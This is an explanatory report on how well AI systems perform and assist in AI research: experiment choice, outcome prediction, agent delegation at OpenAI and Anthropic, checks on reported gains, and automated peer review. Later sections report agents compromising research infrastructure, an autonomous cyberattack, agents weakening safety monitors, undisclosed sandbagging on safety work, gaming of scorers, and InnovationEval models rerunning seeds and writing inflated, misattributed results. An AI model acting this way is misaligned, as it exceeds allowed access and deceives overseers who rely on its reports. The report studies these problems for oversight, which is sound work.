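Fable 5.1 also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, and it seldom stopped an experiment unless it hit a bug. The experts usually changed one thing at a time. They proposed about 49 experiments per attempt and cancelled about five, while Fable 5.1 proposed 24 and cancelled fewer than one. Stopping a run once its early results answer the question is one of the simplest ways to save GPU time, and the most efficient models still miss most of those savings.

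### How far the result reaches

Every TasteVal task gives a clean score, usually within ten minutes. To see how much this helps, Sherburn and Jaffe made versions of four tasks in which the Researcher knew that a hidden score existed but not how the Coder computed it.

| Model | Measure given | Measure withheld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |

The multipliers roughly halved, although with only four tasks neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had worked with the measure, so these figures probably understate how well the models would compare with people who also lacked it.

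When the models had no measure, they built their own tests in almost every attempt. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and the resulting scores often predicted the hidden score poorly. Opus 5.0, a later model, often looked for public datasets that resembled its guess about the hidden test. In a small way, the models were supplying part of the specification themselves, but the same model with the same taste needed about twice as much computing power without a measure as with one.

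Other features of the tasks limit what the result implies. Each task fits on one GPU, whereas a leading company's experiments may occupy thousands. The experiments also run one at a time, which gives a large advantage to a Researcher who learns quickly from each result. Someone in charge of a large cluster has to choose many experiments at once, before seeing any of their results, and TasteVal does not test that.

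TasteVal also doesn't test problem choice. In the TASTE benchmark of Baig and colleagues, which does, the best model did worse than researchers. The benchmarks also differ in feedback, since a Researcher in TasteVal can correct a bad guess after the next experiment, while a judge of proposals in TASTE gets none.

Splitting the work between a Researcher and a Coder does not seem to hide a model's ability, since Opus 4.8 did about as well when it wrote its own code (0.80) as when it worked through the Coder (0.84). The split might have held back the experts, who normally write their own code or at least read it, but nobody ran the same check on them. The monitors rejected more than five of the experts' descriptions per attempt, mostly for being underspecified, though rejections became much rarer as the experts got used to the system. Rejected descriptions used no GPU time, so the effect on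 the multiplier is probably small.

Even with these caveats, TasteVal is strong evidence against a simple version of the claim that research taste will become the scarce skill. When the problem is fixed and experiments quickly return a good measure of success, the best model already chooses experiments at least as efficiently as good researchers do.

### A second opinion at moments when researchers went wrong

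Anthropic tested the same skill on real work. It examined sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had used Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In 129 of them, it found a moment where the researcher chose a direction that temporarily led the work astray. Various Claude models then read only the session up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

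The judge preferred the suggestion from Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51 per cent of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64 per cent. Both figures are based on 129 moments, so each has a margin of error of eight or nine points.

Anthropic selected moments when the researcher was known to have made a poor choice, so the result doesn't show that models make better choices than researchers overall. Anthropic also says the comparison is not like for like, and presents the result as a way to track models over time.

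To check the judge, the company repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20 per cent of these cases. This suggests that it was not simply biased towards Claude's style, since such a judge would have favoured the models in both sets.

The two figures also allow a rough estimate of how a model would do across a whole project. If one decision in five were a detour and the rest were strong moves, a model preferred 64 per cent of the time on detours and 20 per cent otherwise would be preferred for about 29 per cent of all decisions. For the model to be preferred half the time, more than two thirds of the researcher's decisions would have to be detours. Most real decisions are presumably neither blunders nor especially strong, so the true share could well be higher than 29 per cent, but nobody has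 measured it.

Hindsight is another difficulty, because the judge knew where the researcher's choice had led, but nobody had tried the model's alternative. A proposal that sounds sensible can fail for reasons that appear only when someone carries it out, as happened with many of the research ideas that Si's volunteers tested. TasteVal avoids this problem because the Coder runs every experiment the Researcher proposes.

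The result suggests that a researcher could sometimes avoid a detour by asking a model for its view before each costly experiment. Many of its suggestions would be worse than her own plan, though, so the benefit again depends on having the taste to recognize the good ones.

### Predicting results better than experts do

A researcher who can predict the results of some experiments can skip them and use her GPU-hours where she is unsure. Prediction is also easier to test than experimental design, because researchers can ask people and models to predict the results of the same completed experiments.

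Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether language models could predict which of two ideas from a published paper had done better on that paper's benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs of ideas and let it search earlier papers. It was right on 77 per cent of 1,585 new pairs, while leading models without this training did no better than guessing.

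They then recruited 25 experts in language processing, five for each of five topics, to judge 45 of the harder pairs. Most of the experts had published on these topics, but their majority vote was right on only 22 pairs (48.9 per cent), no better than guessing. The trained system was right on 29 (64.4 per cent). Picking the most accurate expert on each topic after the fact raises the human figure to 60 per cent. The margin is uncertain with only 45 pairs, and the experts spent only about nine minutes on each.

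New methods usually beat older ones in the papers that introduce them, so a system could score well by always picking the newer idea. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that the system's accuracy hardly depended on which idea was newer. The system was also right on 63.6 per cent of comparisons drawn from 35 unpublished projects, which it could not have seen before.

Outside AI, how well language models predict experimental results varies by field. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. Predicting results in the natural sciences is much harder. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 405 questions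 about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models answered 14 to 26 per cent correctly, compared with about 20 per cent for human experts.

The *SciPredict* results are more useful broken down by predictability than averaged. The experts also rated how well each outcome could be predicted without doing the experiment. They were right about 5 per cent of the time on the questions they rated least predictable and about 80 per cent of the time on those they rated most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20 per cent however predictable they rated the outcome.

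Knowing which predictions to trust can matter more for choosing experiments than average accuracy does. An expert can skip the experiments whose results she is sure of, and accept that she will be wrong about one in five of them. A model with the same average accuracy gives her no reason to skip any experiment if its confidence doesn't indicate when it is right. The models tested in *SciPredict* date from around the end of 2025, so newer ones may have improved.

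### How well current models predict machine-learning experiments

More recent tests cover machine learning but don't compare the models with people. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), three models proposed and implemented changes to working solutions for eight small problems, such as predicting taxi fares. After exclusions, 269 changes had usable results. Five leading models then predicted each result from the code and a description of the change.

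Opus 5.5 did best. In 82 per cent of cases, it correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt, and the real results explained about half of the variation in its predictions. Under a simple statistical model, if Opus 5.5 picked the most promising of many ideas, it would get on average about 70 per cent of the gain from the best one. All five models underestimated large effects, which is a drawback for anyone looking for rare big improvements.

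Their accuracy also varied a lot between tasks. Opus 5.5's predictions explained 94 per cent of the variation on a task about classifying toxic comments, but only 39 per cent on one about identifying dog breeds. One dog-breed experiment constrained part of the model ten times more strongly at the start. GPT-6 Astra had proposed this change as one that would lower the score, and Opus 5.5 predicted a large drop. The score instead rose substantially, so a laboratory that had skipped the experiment because of either prediction would have missed a real improvement.

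Bansal and colleagues ran each change only once, so some of the errors may be due to luck in training. Sherburn and Jaffe measured that luck in a similar test on 1,173 TasteVal experiments. They scaled each error by how much scores typically changed from one experiment to the next. Predicting that the next score would equal the last gave an average error of 0.61, and even a perfect predictor would have an average error of at least 0.21 because of chance. The best models' average error was about halfway between the two.

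Prediction in this test has improved by only about 0.05 a year. The compute multiplier has grown much faster, which suggests that models are becoming better experimenters mostly in ways other than prediction. A researcher can notice that two explanations remain and find a run that distinguishes between them without forecasting an exact score.

### Supplying models with experience

Models may predict poorly because they lack experience with the system they are working on. *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, by a team led from Amazon, tests this with 2,653 records of real experiments in nine research settings. Each record describes a change and its effect. The team gave models some of the records and asked them to rank changes they had not seen.

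In one setting, the team tested 13 models with and without the records, scoring their rankings with a correlation that is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for a random one. Scores ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without the records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them, so the worst model with the records did better than the best one without them. Increasing one model's reasoning effort from low to maximum raised its score from 0.61 to 0.65, whereas adding the records at low effort brought it to 0.89.

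Experience also helped in settings it did not come from. When a model had to choose three of 16 candidate experiments for a new setting, records from four other settings roughly halved the loss from missing the best candidate. Transferring experience takes judgement, though. In one case, a small language model already used a training method whose variants had usually helped in other settings. A simple statistical rule based on those records predicted that trying a variant would bring a gain, but the language model asked to make the same prediction took the existing setup into account and correctly predicted a loss.

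These results bear on whether taste is scarce. A person takes years to develop a feel for what works and can pass on only part of it. If much of that feel comes from having seen many results, a company can give it to a model by keeping good records and letting the model read them. The records are expensive to produce, since the 2,653 experiments took about 172,000 GPU-hours. But every copy of a model can use them at once, and the company keeps them when researchers leave.

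Choosing better experiments saves computing time. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, changed a research agent so that it drafted 15 possible next steps instead of one. A model compared the drafts in a knockout tournament to choose which to run. The agent then needed about 15 hours to match what it had previously achieved in 24, a compute multiplier of 1.6.

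In a second version, the model could run small pilot experiments before choosing. The pilots used GPU time and slowed the agent at first, but its final score was higher. On a scale where 1 matches the best published result, the original agent scored 0.684, the version without pilots 0.711 and the version with them 0.729. Running every draft in full and keeping the best would have scored 0.748 but required a prohibitive amount of compute. The version with pilots therefore achieved most of the improvement over the original agent that perfect foresight about the next step would have given. The researcher in the arithmetic project should likewise do one informative run before committing to anything larger.

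Developers can also train a model to propose better experiments. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*. They estimated that testing every proposal to see whether it worked would take over a million GPU-hours, so they used a second model, given 100 real records, to predict how well each proposal would do, and rewarded the first model according to the predictions.

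The trained model is fairly small, but on one family of test problems its proposals improved language models by an average of 0.017 bits per byte, compared with 0.0065 for GPT-6-sol, a much stronger general model. Giving GPT-6-sol 300 real records to read did not raise its average. The trained model's average was higher because its successes were larger. It won only 52 per cent of direct comparisons with the GPT-6-sol that had read the records, and more of its proposals made the language models worse (39 per cent against 30).

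The training worked only because Lin and colleagues kept running real experiments. A model rewarded for predicted success learns to make proposals that the predictor overrates. When the predictor's records stayed fixed, its rankings of new proposals eventually became worse than random, even as the scores it gave them kept rising. Lin and colleagues largely prevented this by regularly testing some of the top-rated proposals and adding the measured results to the records.

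## Delegating the coding and the experiment runs

Once the researcher chooses her next experiment, someone has to write the code, start the run, watch it and collect the results. She did all this herself in the arithmetic project, and it took most of her working hours. At the leading AI companies, agents now do much of this work. If she used agents, she would spend those hours telling them what to do, helping when they get stuck and reading what they produce.

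Most of the evidence on this way of working comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have published figures about their own staff. Both companies sell these agents, so they benefit if the figures impress people. OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, an essay about the business value of AI, repeats one of the research figures shortly after saying that usage-based pricing lets customers spend more.

### A day with several agents

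Suppose the researcher starts her morning by reading what three agents did overnight. One has finished the run with the hardest problems held back. Another was speeding up the training program and has stopped to ask whether it may change how the data loads. The third has written a reading test, and she can see from ten sample questions that it is too easy. She answers the question, rewrites the request for the test and asks a fourth agent to chart the results so far. Before she has finished with the chart, one of the other agents needs an answer from her.

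OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) describes a similar routine. Researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once. A growing number run four or more agents at a time, including subagents, which are agents that other agents start. The median researcher used agents only modestly in January, but by mid-August was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. At the same prices, a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth a day.

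OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, published on 18 November, puts daily use in October at $2,400 for the median researcher and $23,000 at the 90th percentile, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). This fourfold rise from the earlier figures in about two months fits the trend in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, an analysis for Epoch AI. Some of the rise may come from researchers switching to more expensive models, which would raise the dollar value even if the agents did no more work.

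OpenAI is probably not unusual in this. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, thinks 2026 was the year nearly everyone took up this way of working.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by the six phases of Epoch's task list. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and run monitoring, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. OpenAI measured these shares in tokens. A decision to drop a project fits in one sentence, whereas a training script runs to hundreds of lines, so planning would be a small share even if agents did all of it. OpenAI's direct statement that people still do the planning is better evidence than the token share.

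Researchers are also running more experiments. In August 2026, the number per active experimenter reached its highest level since the data began in January 2025. It rose along with the use of coding agents, but OpenAI's computing power also grew a lot. The researcher in the arithmetic project could run twice as many experiments with 800 GPU-hours as with 400, with or without an agent.

The drop in researchers asking colleagues for help is harder to explain without agents. Several OpenAI teams have held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Researchers' experiments presumably still break, so they must be getting help somewhere else.

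This saves both sides time, but some people miss the contact. An Anthropic employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* wrote that work used to rely on small favours between colleagues, such as help getting a script running. Asking Claude is faster and leaves nobody owing a favour, the employee wrote, but "each of these is a lost bid for human collaboration".

### The "research intern" and the 3.1 agent-workdays

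In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and it now says it has one. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Under this definition, a person still chooses the problem and specifies the task. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

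The most widely repeated number from the September report is that OpenAI's research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this into 24.8 hours of agent running time for each eight-hour human day. Until June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

Running time measures how long agents are busy, which can differ greatly from how much they get done. Suppose a researcher sets three agents to work on the same script for eight hours each, and only one succeeds. The script would have taken her three hours to write, and she spends two hours on instructions and checking. The agents have run for three workdays in total and saved her one hour. If they had been twice as fast, the ratio would have been half as large, but she would still have saved one hour. The ratio can also understate the gain, since an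 agent sometimes does in an hour what would take a person a day.

EconoTimes reports that the median researcher in a survey in the November report would give up 40 per cent of the team's headcount, or 30 per cent of its computing power, to keep the agents. If a team of ten would accept losing four people, its members must think that six people with agents can do the work of ten without them, or about 1.7 people's work each. This estimate is rough because the question was hypothetical, and respondents may have imagined losing their least productive colleagues, in which case the true figure is lower.

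### Code, output and speed at Anthropic

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90 per cent or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code that are never merged.

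The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines ignores quality. Claude's share alone is more than six times what an engineer merged per day in 2024, so most of it must be code that people would not otherwise have written.

Claude did some work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April, it made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years.

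In March, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams on how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, counting only projects they would have been doing anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR found that developers overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

The available measures give very different impressions of how much has changed:

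| Measure | Increase | Where and when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens generated by the median researcher | More than 50 times | OpenAI, November 2025 to June 2026 |
| Lines of code merged per engineer | 8 times | Anthropic, 2024 to mid-2026 |
| Output with AI, as staff estimate it | 4 times | Anthropic, March 2026 |
| Work per person, from the headcount question | About 1.7 times | OpenAI, November 2026 |
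| Pace of progress in capabilities | About 2 times | METR's assessment of Anthropic, November 2026 |

Johnston, Holtz and colleagues report the token count in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of OpenAI's own usage data. The rows cover different companies and periods, but the measures of raw activity have clearly grown far more than those closer to finished research. Only the last row comes from an outside organisation, METR, though Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted some of METR's report.

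Anthropic also gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so Anthropic warns against treating it as a gain in real training. The human figure also covers at most a day's work, so it does not show what an expert could achieve in a month. But on a task with a fixed goal and an immediate check, the model went well beyond what a skilled person does in a working day, which it had not done eleven months earlier.

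AI systems do far less of the work without close direction. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic figures showing that AI systems completed 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. If Claude writes over 80 per cent of the code but does only about a quarter of the work under light supervision, people are probably still directing much of its coding closely.

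Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes the model as "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". This is compatible with the 26 per cent, because people can pick out the quarter of the work that suits an agent, whereas a human researcher has to do the rest as well. The judgement is also part of a risk assessment, in which a model that matched the staff would count as more dangerous. Anthropic therefore has an interest in reporting impressive figures to customers and modest ones in safety reviews.

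### How often agents need help

OpenAI classifies delegated tasks by how long they would take a person and estimates how often agents finish them without human intervention. EconoTimes gives these figures from the November report:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate. If they have learned which tasks suit agents, the success rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same. If they have started delegating harder tasks of the same length, the agents have improved more than the table shows.

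At October's rate, a researcher who hands out six of the longer tasks can expect about two to finish unaided and the other four to need her help or fail. In the September report, more than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks from the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. Each time she intervenes, she has to return to a problem she may not have thought about for hours, so the number of agents she can usefully run depends on how often they interrupt her.

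Agents' success also depends on the kind of task. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded without help on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (the systems that run finished models for users). A likely reason is that a stalled run is easy to recognise, while serving code has to be fast and reliable and fit into a large existing system.

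Anthropic's success rate of 76 per cent on its most open-ended tasks is not comparable with OpenAI's 35 per cent, because Anthropic grouped tasks by how open-ended they were and OpenAI grouped them by length. Each company also used its own AI system to decide what counted as a success. But the companies agree on the direction of change. Anthropic reports that for a year its staff have been correcting, redirecting and taking over from Claude less and less, even on the most complex work.

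### Delegating a task or doing it by hand

METR tracks the length of software task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a human. This rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. A researcher deciding whether to delegate also needs to know what the failures look like. A 50 per cent success rate is very useful if failures are obvious and quick to repair, but it could be worse than no help if they look like successes.

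She can estimate how many hours delegating a job would take her, including the time to write the instructions, check the result, repair visible failures and deal with the consequences of any error she misses. The next table gives estimates for three jobs in the arithmetic project, using invented numbers. Since she makes mistakes too, the chance of a missed error in the table is the extra chance compared with doing the job herself.

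| Job | By hand | Instructions and checking | Repairs | Missed errors | Total if delegated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watching the training runs | 4 hours | 0.2 | 20% chance of 1 hour = 0.2 | 1% chance of 10 hours = 0.1 | 0.5 hours |
| Writing the sorting script | 3 hours | 0.5 | 50% chance of 1.5 hours = 0.75 | 2% chance of 10 hours = 0.2 | 1.45 hours |
| Writing the program that marks answers | 1 hour | 0.3 | 20% chance of 1 hour = 0.2 | 5% chance of 40 hours = 2.0 | 2.5 hours |

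She should delegate the first two jobs and write the marking program herself, though it is the shortest and an agent would probably get it right. Every score in the project depends on that program. If it marks "0.50" as wrong when the answer key has "0.5", all the models will look worse than they are, perhaps by different amounts. An agent with fewer visible failures would hardly change the decision, because repairs take up little of the total time. To change it, she would need to cut the chance of a missed error from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent without spending more time on checking.

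Longer jobs are better candidates for delegation because instructions for a three-hour job may take no longer to write than instructions for a one-hour job. A clear goal also helps because it makes the instructions short and failures easy to see. The sorting script's goal is less clear than it looks, because "from easy to hard" doesn't define difficulty. An agent might sort by the length of the text, which would put a wordy problem about adding two apples after a short one about dividing fractions. The script would run without errors, and the models trained on the sorted problems would probably show no gain. She might then conclude that ordering by difficulty doesn't matter, though she had never tested it. If she hasn't yet decided what she means by difficulty, writing the first version herself may be the quickest way to find out.

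### Signs of bad delegation

Poor delegation is easiest to see when an agent keeps asking questions or the researcher keeps redoing its work. She loses time, but she knows why and can write better instructions or do the task herself.

It can also take the form of too much output. Anthropic says its staff now produce far more new ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue, and human review of code has become a bottleneck there.

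Some people lose track of their own work. One Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. Another felt on good days that nothing they did mattered, because everything was automated and done better than they could ever do it. On days when everything broke, they wrote, "I realize I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore". Anthropic chose these quotations from internal discussions, so they don't show how common the experience is. But losing track is an understandable result of approving work instead of doing it. People usually remember why each part of a script is there if they wrote it, but after approving five agents' scripts in a week, they may have to work that out when one fails.

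Suppose one of the sorted training runs stalls overnight. An agent restarts it from the last saved copy but mistakenly goes back to the start of the data, so the model trains on the easy problems twice and never reaches the hardest ones. In the morning the researcher has three scores, 60, 61 and 57, and the low one could be chance. If the agent recorded the restart and she reads the record, she can find the cause in minutes. Otherwise she will probably average the three and report a smaller gain than the method produces.

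Agents can also do damage outside the task. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that provides isolated training environments after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It restored the service with tighter restrictions, and training by reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's AI launched an autonomous cyberattack on the company Hugging Face. In response, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

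Such incidents harm the whole laboratory, and sometimes outsiders. A researcher who counts only her own hours, as in the table of three jobs, ignores this harm and will tend to give agents more freedom than is good for her colleagues. The company therefore has to set some of the limits on delegation itself, by restricting what any agent can access, no matter who is using it.

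## Checking whether a machine's result is true

Suppose an agent reports that it has found a better way to train the arithmetic model. It had a second model rate the difficulty of each practice problem, then sorted the problems from easy to hard, and the score rose from 57 to 61 per cent. The researcher did not watch any of the runs. Before she recommends the method for a much larger model, she has to find out whether the gain is real and what caused it.

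### Five checks on a reported gain

She first reruns the method with new random seeds. A seed is the number a program uses to generate its random choices, such as a model's starting values, so a new seed shows how the method does when those choices differ. Three new runs average 60, so about one point of the reported gain was probably luck.

Some agents account for this kind of luck without being told to. The AI company Prime Intellect had agents look for better training recipes and gave them a slightly exaggerated estimate of how much results vary by chance. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the variation itself, and those runs tended to rank higher. In 42, it also found that scores vary slightly even with the same seed, because GPUs do not repeat calculations exactly. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so comparing two recipes on the same seed can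 reveal a difference that comparing them on different seeds would miss. Fable 5.1, by contrast, rarely repeated an experiment in TasteVal.

Next she compares the methods using the same amount of compute. The agent had also lengthened the training, so each of its runs took 60 GPU-hours instead of 40. Models trained on shuffled problems for 60 GPU-hours average 58.5. Half of the remaining gain therefore came from the extra training, which helps the old method as well.

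A researcher can search for prior work without using GPU time. The search can catch old ideas that the agent has renamed, provided she looks for the problem as well as the agent's name for its method. If someone has already published the method, she may also learn how it did on larger models. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) classified 252 solutions that agents had produced for AI research tasks. After a manual review, only three counted as novel, while 16 exploited shortcuts in the evaluation. So when an unfamiliar method gets a high score, she has reason to look harder for a loophole.

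Then she runs an ablation, which means she removes the claimed cause and tests again. She replaces the second model's ratings with a count of the digits in each problem and changes nothing else. The score is 59.8, almost the same as before. Sorting may help, but the ratings add no benefit that she can detect. Without this check, she might have paid to rate every problem in a far larger collection.

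Her last check uses data that the agent has never seen, in case it has tuned its method to the visible test. Bespoke Labs designed its benchmark AutoResearchExam to address this problem. Agents work on each of 29 tasks for 24 hours and try to raise a visible score, but a hidden test determines their ranking. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research system that keeps its scoring programs and hidden data where the agents cannot change them, because the agents are good enough to game any scorer they can read.

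| Check | New method | Compared with | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's report | 61 | 57 (shuffled) | 4 |
| New seeds | 60 | 57 (shuffled) | 3 |
| Equal cost | 60 | 58.5 (shuffled, longer training) | 1.5 |
| Claimed cause removed | 60 | 59.8 (sorted by digits) | 0.2 |
| Unseen problems | 53 | 52.5 (shuffled, longer training) | 0.5 |

On unfamiliar problems, the four-point gain has shrunk to half a point, and three runs of each method are too few to distinguish that from no gain. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed to confirm it. Because identical runs vary by about a point, she needs two runs of each method for a two-point gain to be two standard deviations above zero, which takes 160 GPU-hours at 40 per run. A one-point gain needs eight runs of each (640 GPU-hours), and a half-point gain needs 32 of each (2,560 GPU-hours).

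### InnovationEval

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how Epoch AI gave agents a whole research project and then checked their reports. The test, InnovationEval, measures whether a model can discover a machine-learning technique as good as one that people recently published and that the model has never seen. The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

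Epoch asked two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a technique for the later stage of training that would beat a strong existing method. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Each chose its own ideas, wrote the code, analysed the results and kept going until it succeeded or gave up.

Only Sol improved on the existing method, and it seems to have done so by copying earlier techniques available to it. On a generous reading, its method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of the method that fell within the task, the figure dropped to 15 per cent. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

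Both models nevertheless wrote up their work as though it had succeeded. After struggling to make progress, they had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced better scores. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would falsely inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of the measures, and Sol's left them out.

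The write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. They gave detailed explanations of mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work that the models had drawn on in their reasoning. Owen and Bye do not call the write-ups directly untrue. What the agents left out would have been the main thing misleading a reader, and omissions are harder to notice than a false number. It is unclear how much the models meant to cheat and how much they were confused, but someone has to check the results in either case.

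While Epoch was finishing the study, newer models appeared whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, so they no longer had to invent the method. They still fell short of SDPO's score. GPT-6 Astra came closest, with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. Its write-up did not mention SDPO or any other earlier work as the basis, although Astra had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO, gave up after several negative results, and presented as its main novelty a change that contributed little to its score. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper, but it did not match the paper's result either. The models evidently had trouble making the idea work even when they already had it.

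Fable 5.1 abandoned a method that works, which is the opposite error from reporting an inflated gain. The five checks would miss this error because they apply only to claims of success. A laboratory could look for it by sometimes giving agents a method known to work and seeing whether they report a failure. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Such work could also make good ideas look like failures.

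InnovationEval covers one technique and only a few attempts, so it is weak evidence of how often agents fail. The standard was also high, because SDPO is a published success and many human teams with the same baseline and 3,000 GPU-hours would presumably have found nothing as good. Published human results need checking too. *More Methods, Better Agents?* (2026) tests self-distillation methods, the family that includes SDPO, against strong baselines, and argues that a growing number of reported gains need not show which ideas are worth building on.

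### How ten runs make a useless method look good

When scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, even if the method has no effect. A single run has only about a 1 in 16 chance of scoring that high.

In the arithmetic project, ten runs of a useless method would average 57, and the best would typically score about 58.5. If the agent compares its best run with one run of the old method, the useless method has a 10/11, or 91 per cent, chance of winning, because all 11 runs come from the same distribution and each is equally likely to score highest. Running the winner again with a new seed removes the advantage, because the new run's expected score is 57.

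The damage is greater when agents try many ideas. Suppose an agent tests 100 ideas, of which five work, and reports a gain whenever a score passes a set threshold. In any one run, a useless idea passes 5 per cent of the time and a working idea 80 per cent of the time. The table compares running each idea once with running it ten times and keeping the best score.

| | One run per idea | Best of ten runs per idea |
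| --- | --- | --- |
| Working ideas reported | 4 | 5 |
| Useless ideas reported | About 5 | About 38 |
| Share of reported gains that are real | 46% | 12% |
| GPU-hours to rerun each reported gain once | About 350 | About 1,700 |
| Share that are real among those that pass again | 93% | 68% |

Even when an agent reports its results honestly, more than half of the gains it lists are false, because most ideas don't work. Testing each listed idea with one new run removes most of the false gains. If the agent reported only its best runs, the same check takes five times as much computing, and about a third of the gains that pass are still false. The researcher could plan for this if she knew how many runs the agent made to get each score, but an agent that leaves out its reruns withholds that number, which is the one she needs most.

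### What peer review can and cannot show

Scientists also rely on peer review, in which other researchers read a paper and recommend accepting or rejecting it. For *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), Yamada, Lange and colleagues submitted machine-written papers to a 2025 workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Their system, The AI Scientist, received only the workshop's broad theme. It proposed ideas, ran experiments and wrote the manuscripts, while people picked the most promising outputs at each stage. The organisers had agreed to the test, and the reviewers knew that some submissions were machine-written but not which ones.

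Yamada and colleagues submitted three entirely machine-written papers to a workshop. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, and became the first such paper to pass a workshop's peer review. The team then withdrew it, as they had planned to do whatever the outcome. The workshop accepted 70 per cent of its submissions, compared with 32 per cent at the main conference. Even if each of the three papers had only a 30 per cent chance of acceptance, there would be about a two in three chance that at least one would pass. The team's own reviewers judged that none of the papers was good enough for the main conference.

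Yamada and colleagues also built an automated reviewer, which agreed with conference decisions about as well as human reviewers agree with each other. On papers from 2025, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and on rejected ones) was 66 per cent, the same as for people in an earlier study. But their errors were very different. The automated reviewer accepted 52 per cent of the papers it should have rejected, compared with 17 per cent for human reviewers, and rejected 17 per cent of those it should have accepted, compared with 52 per cent for human reviewers.

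This matters when machines write papers in bulk. If ten out of 100 papers deserved acceptance, the automated reviewer would accept about eight of them, along with 47 of the other 90. Human reviewers would accept about five of the ten and 15 of the others. The automated reviewer would be the better choice for someone who wants to miss very few good papers and has time to check 55, but it would be a poor choice for making the final decision.

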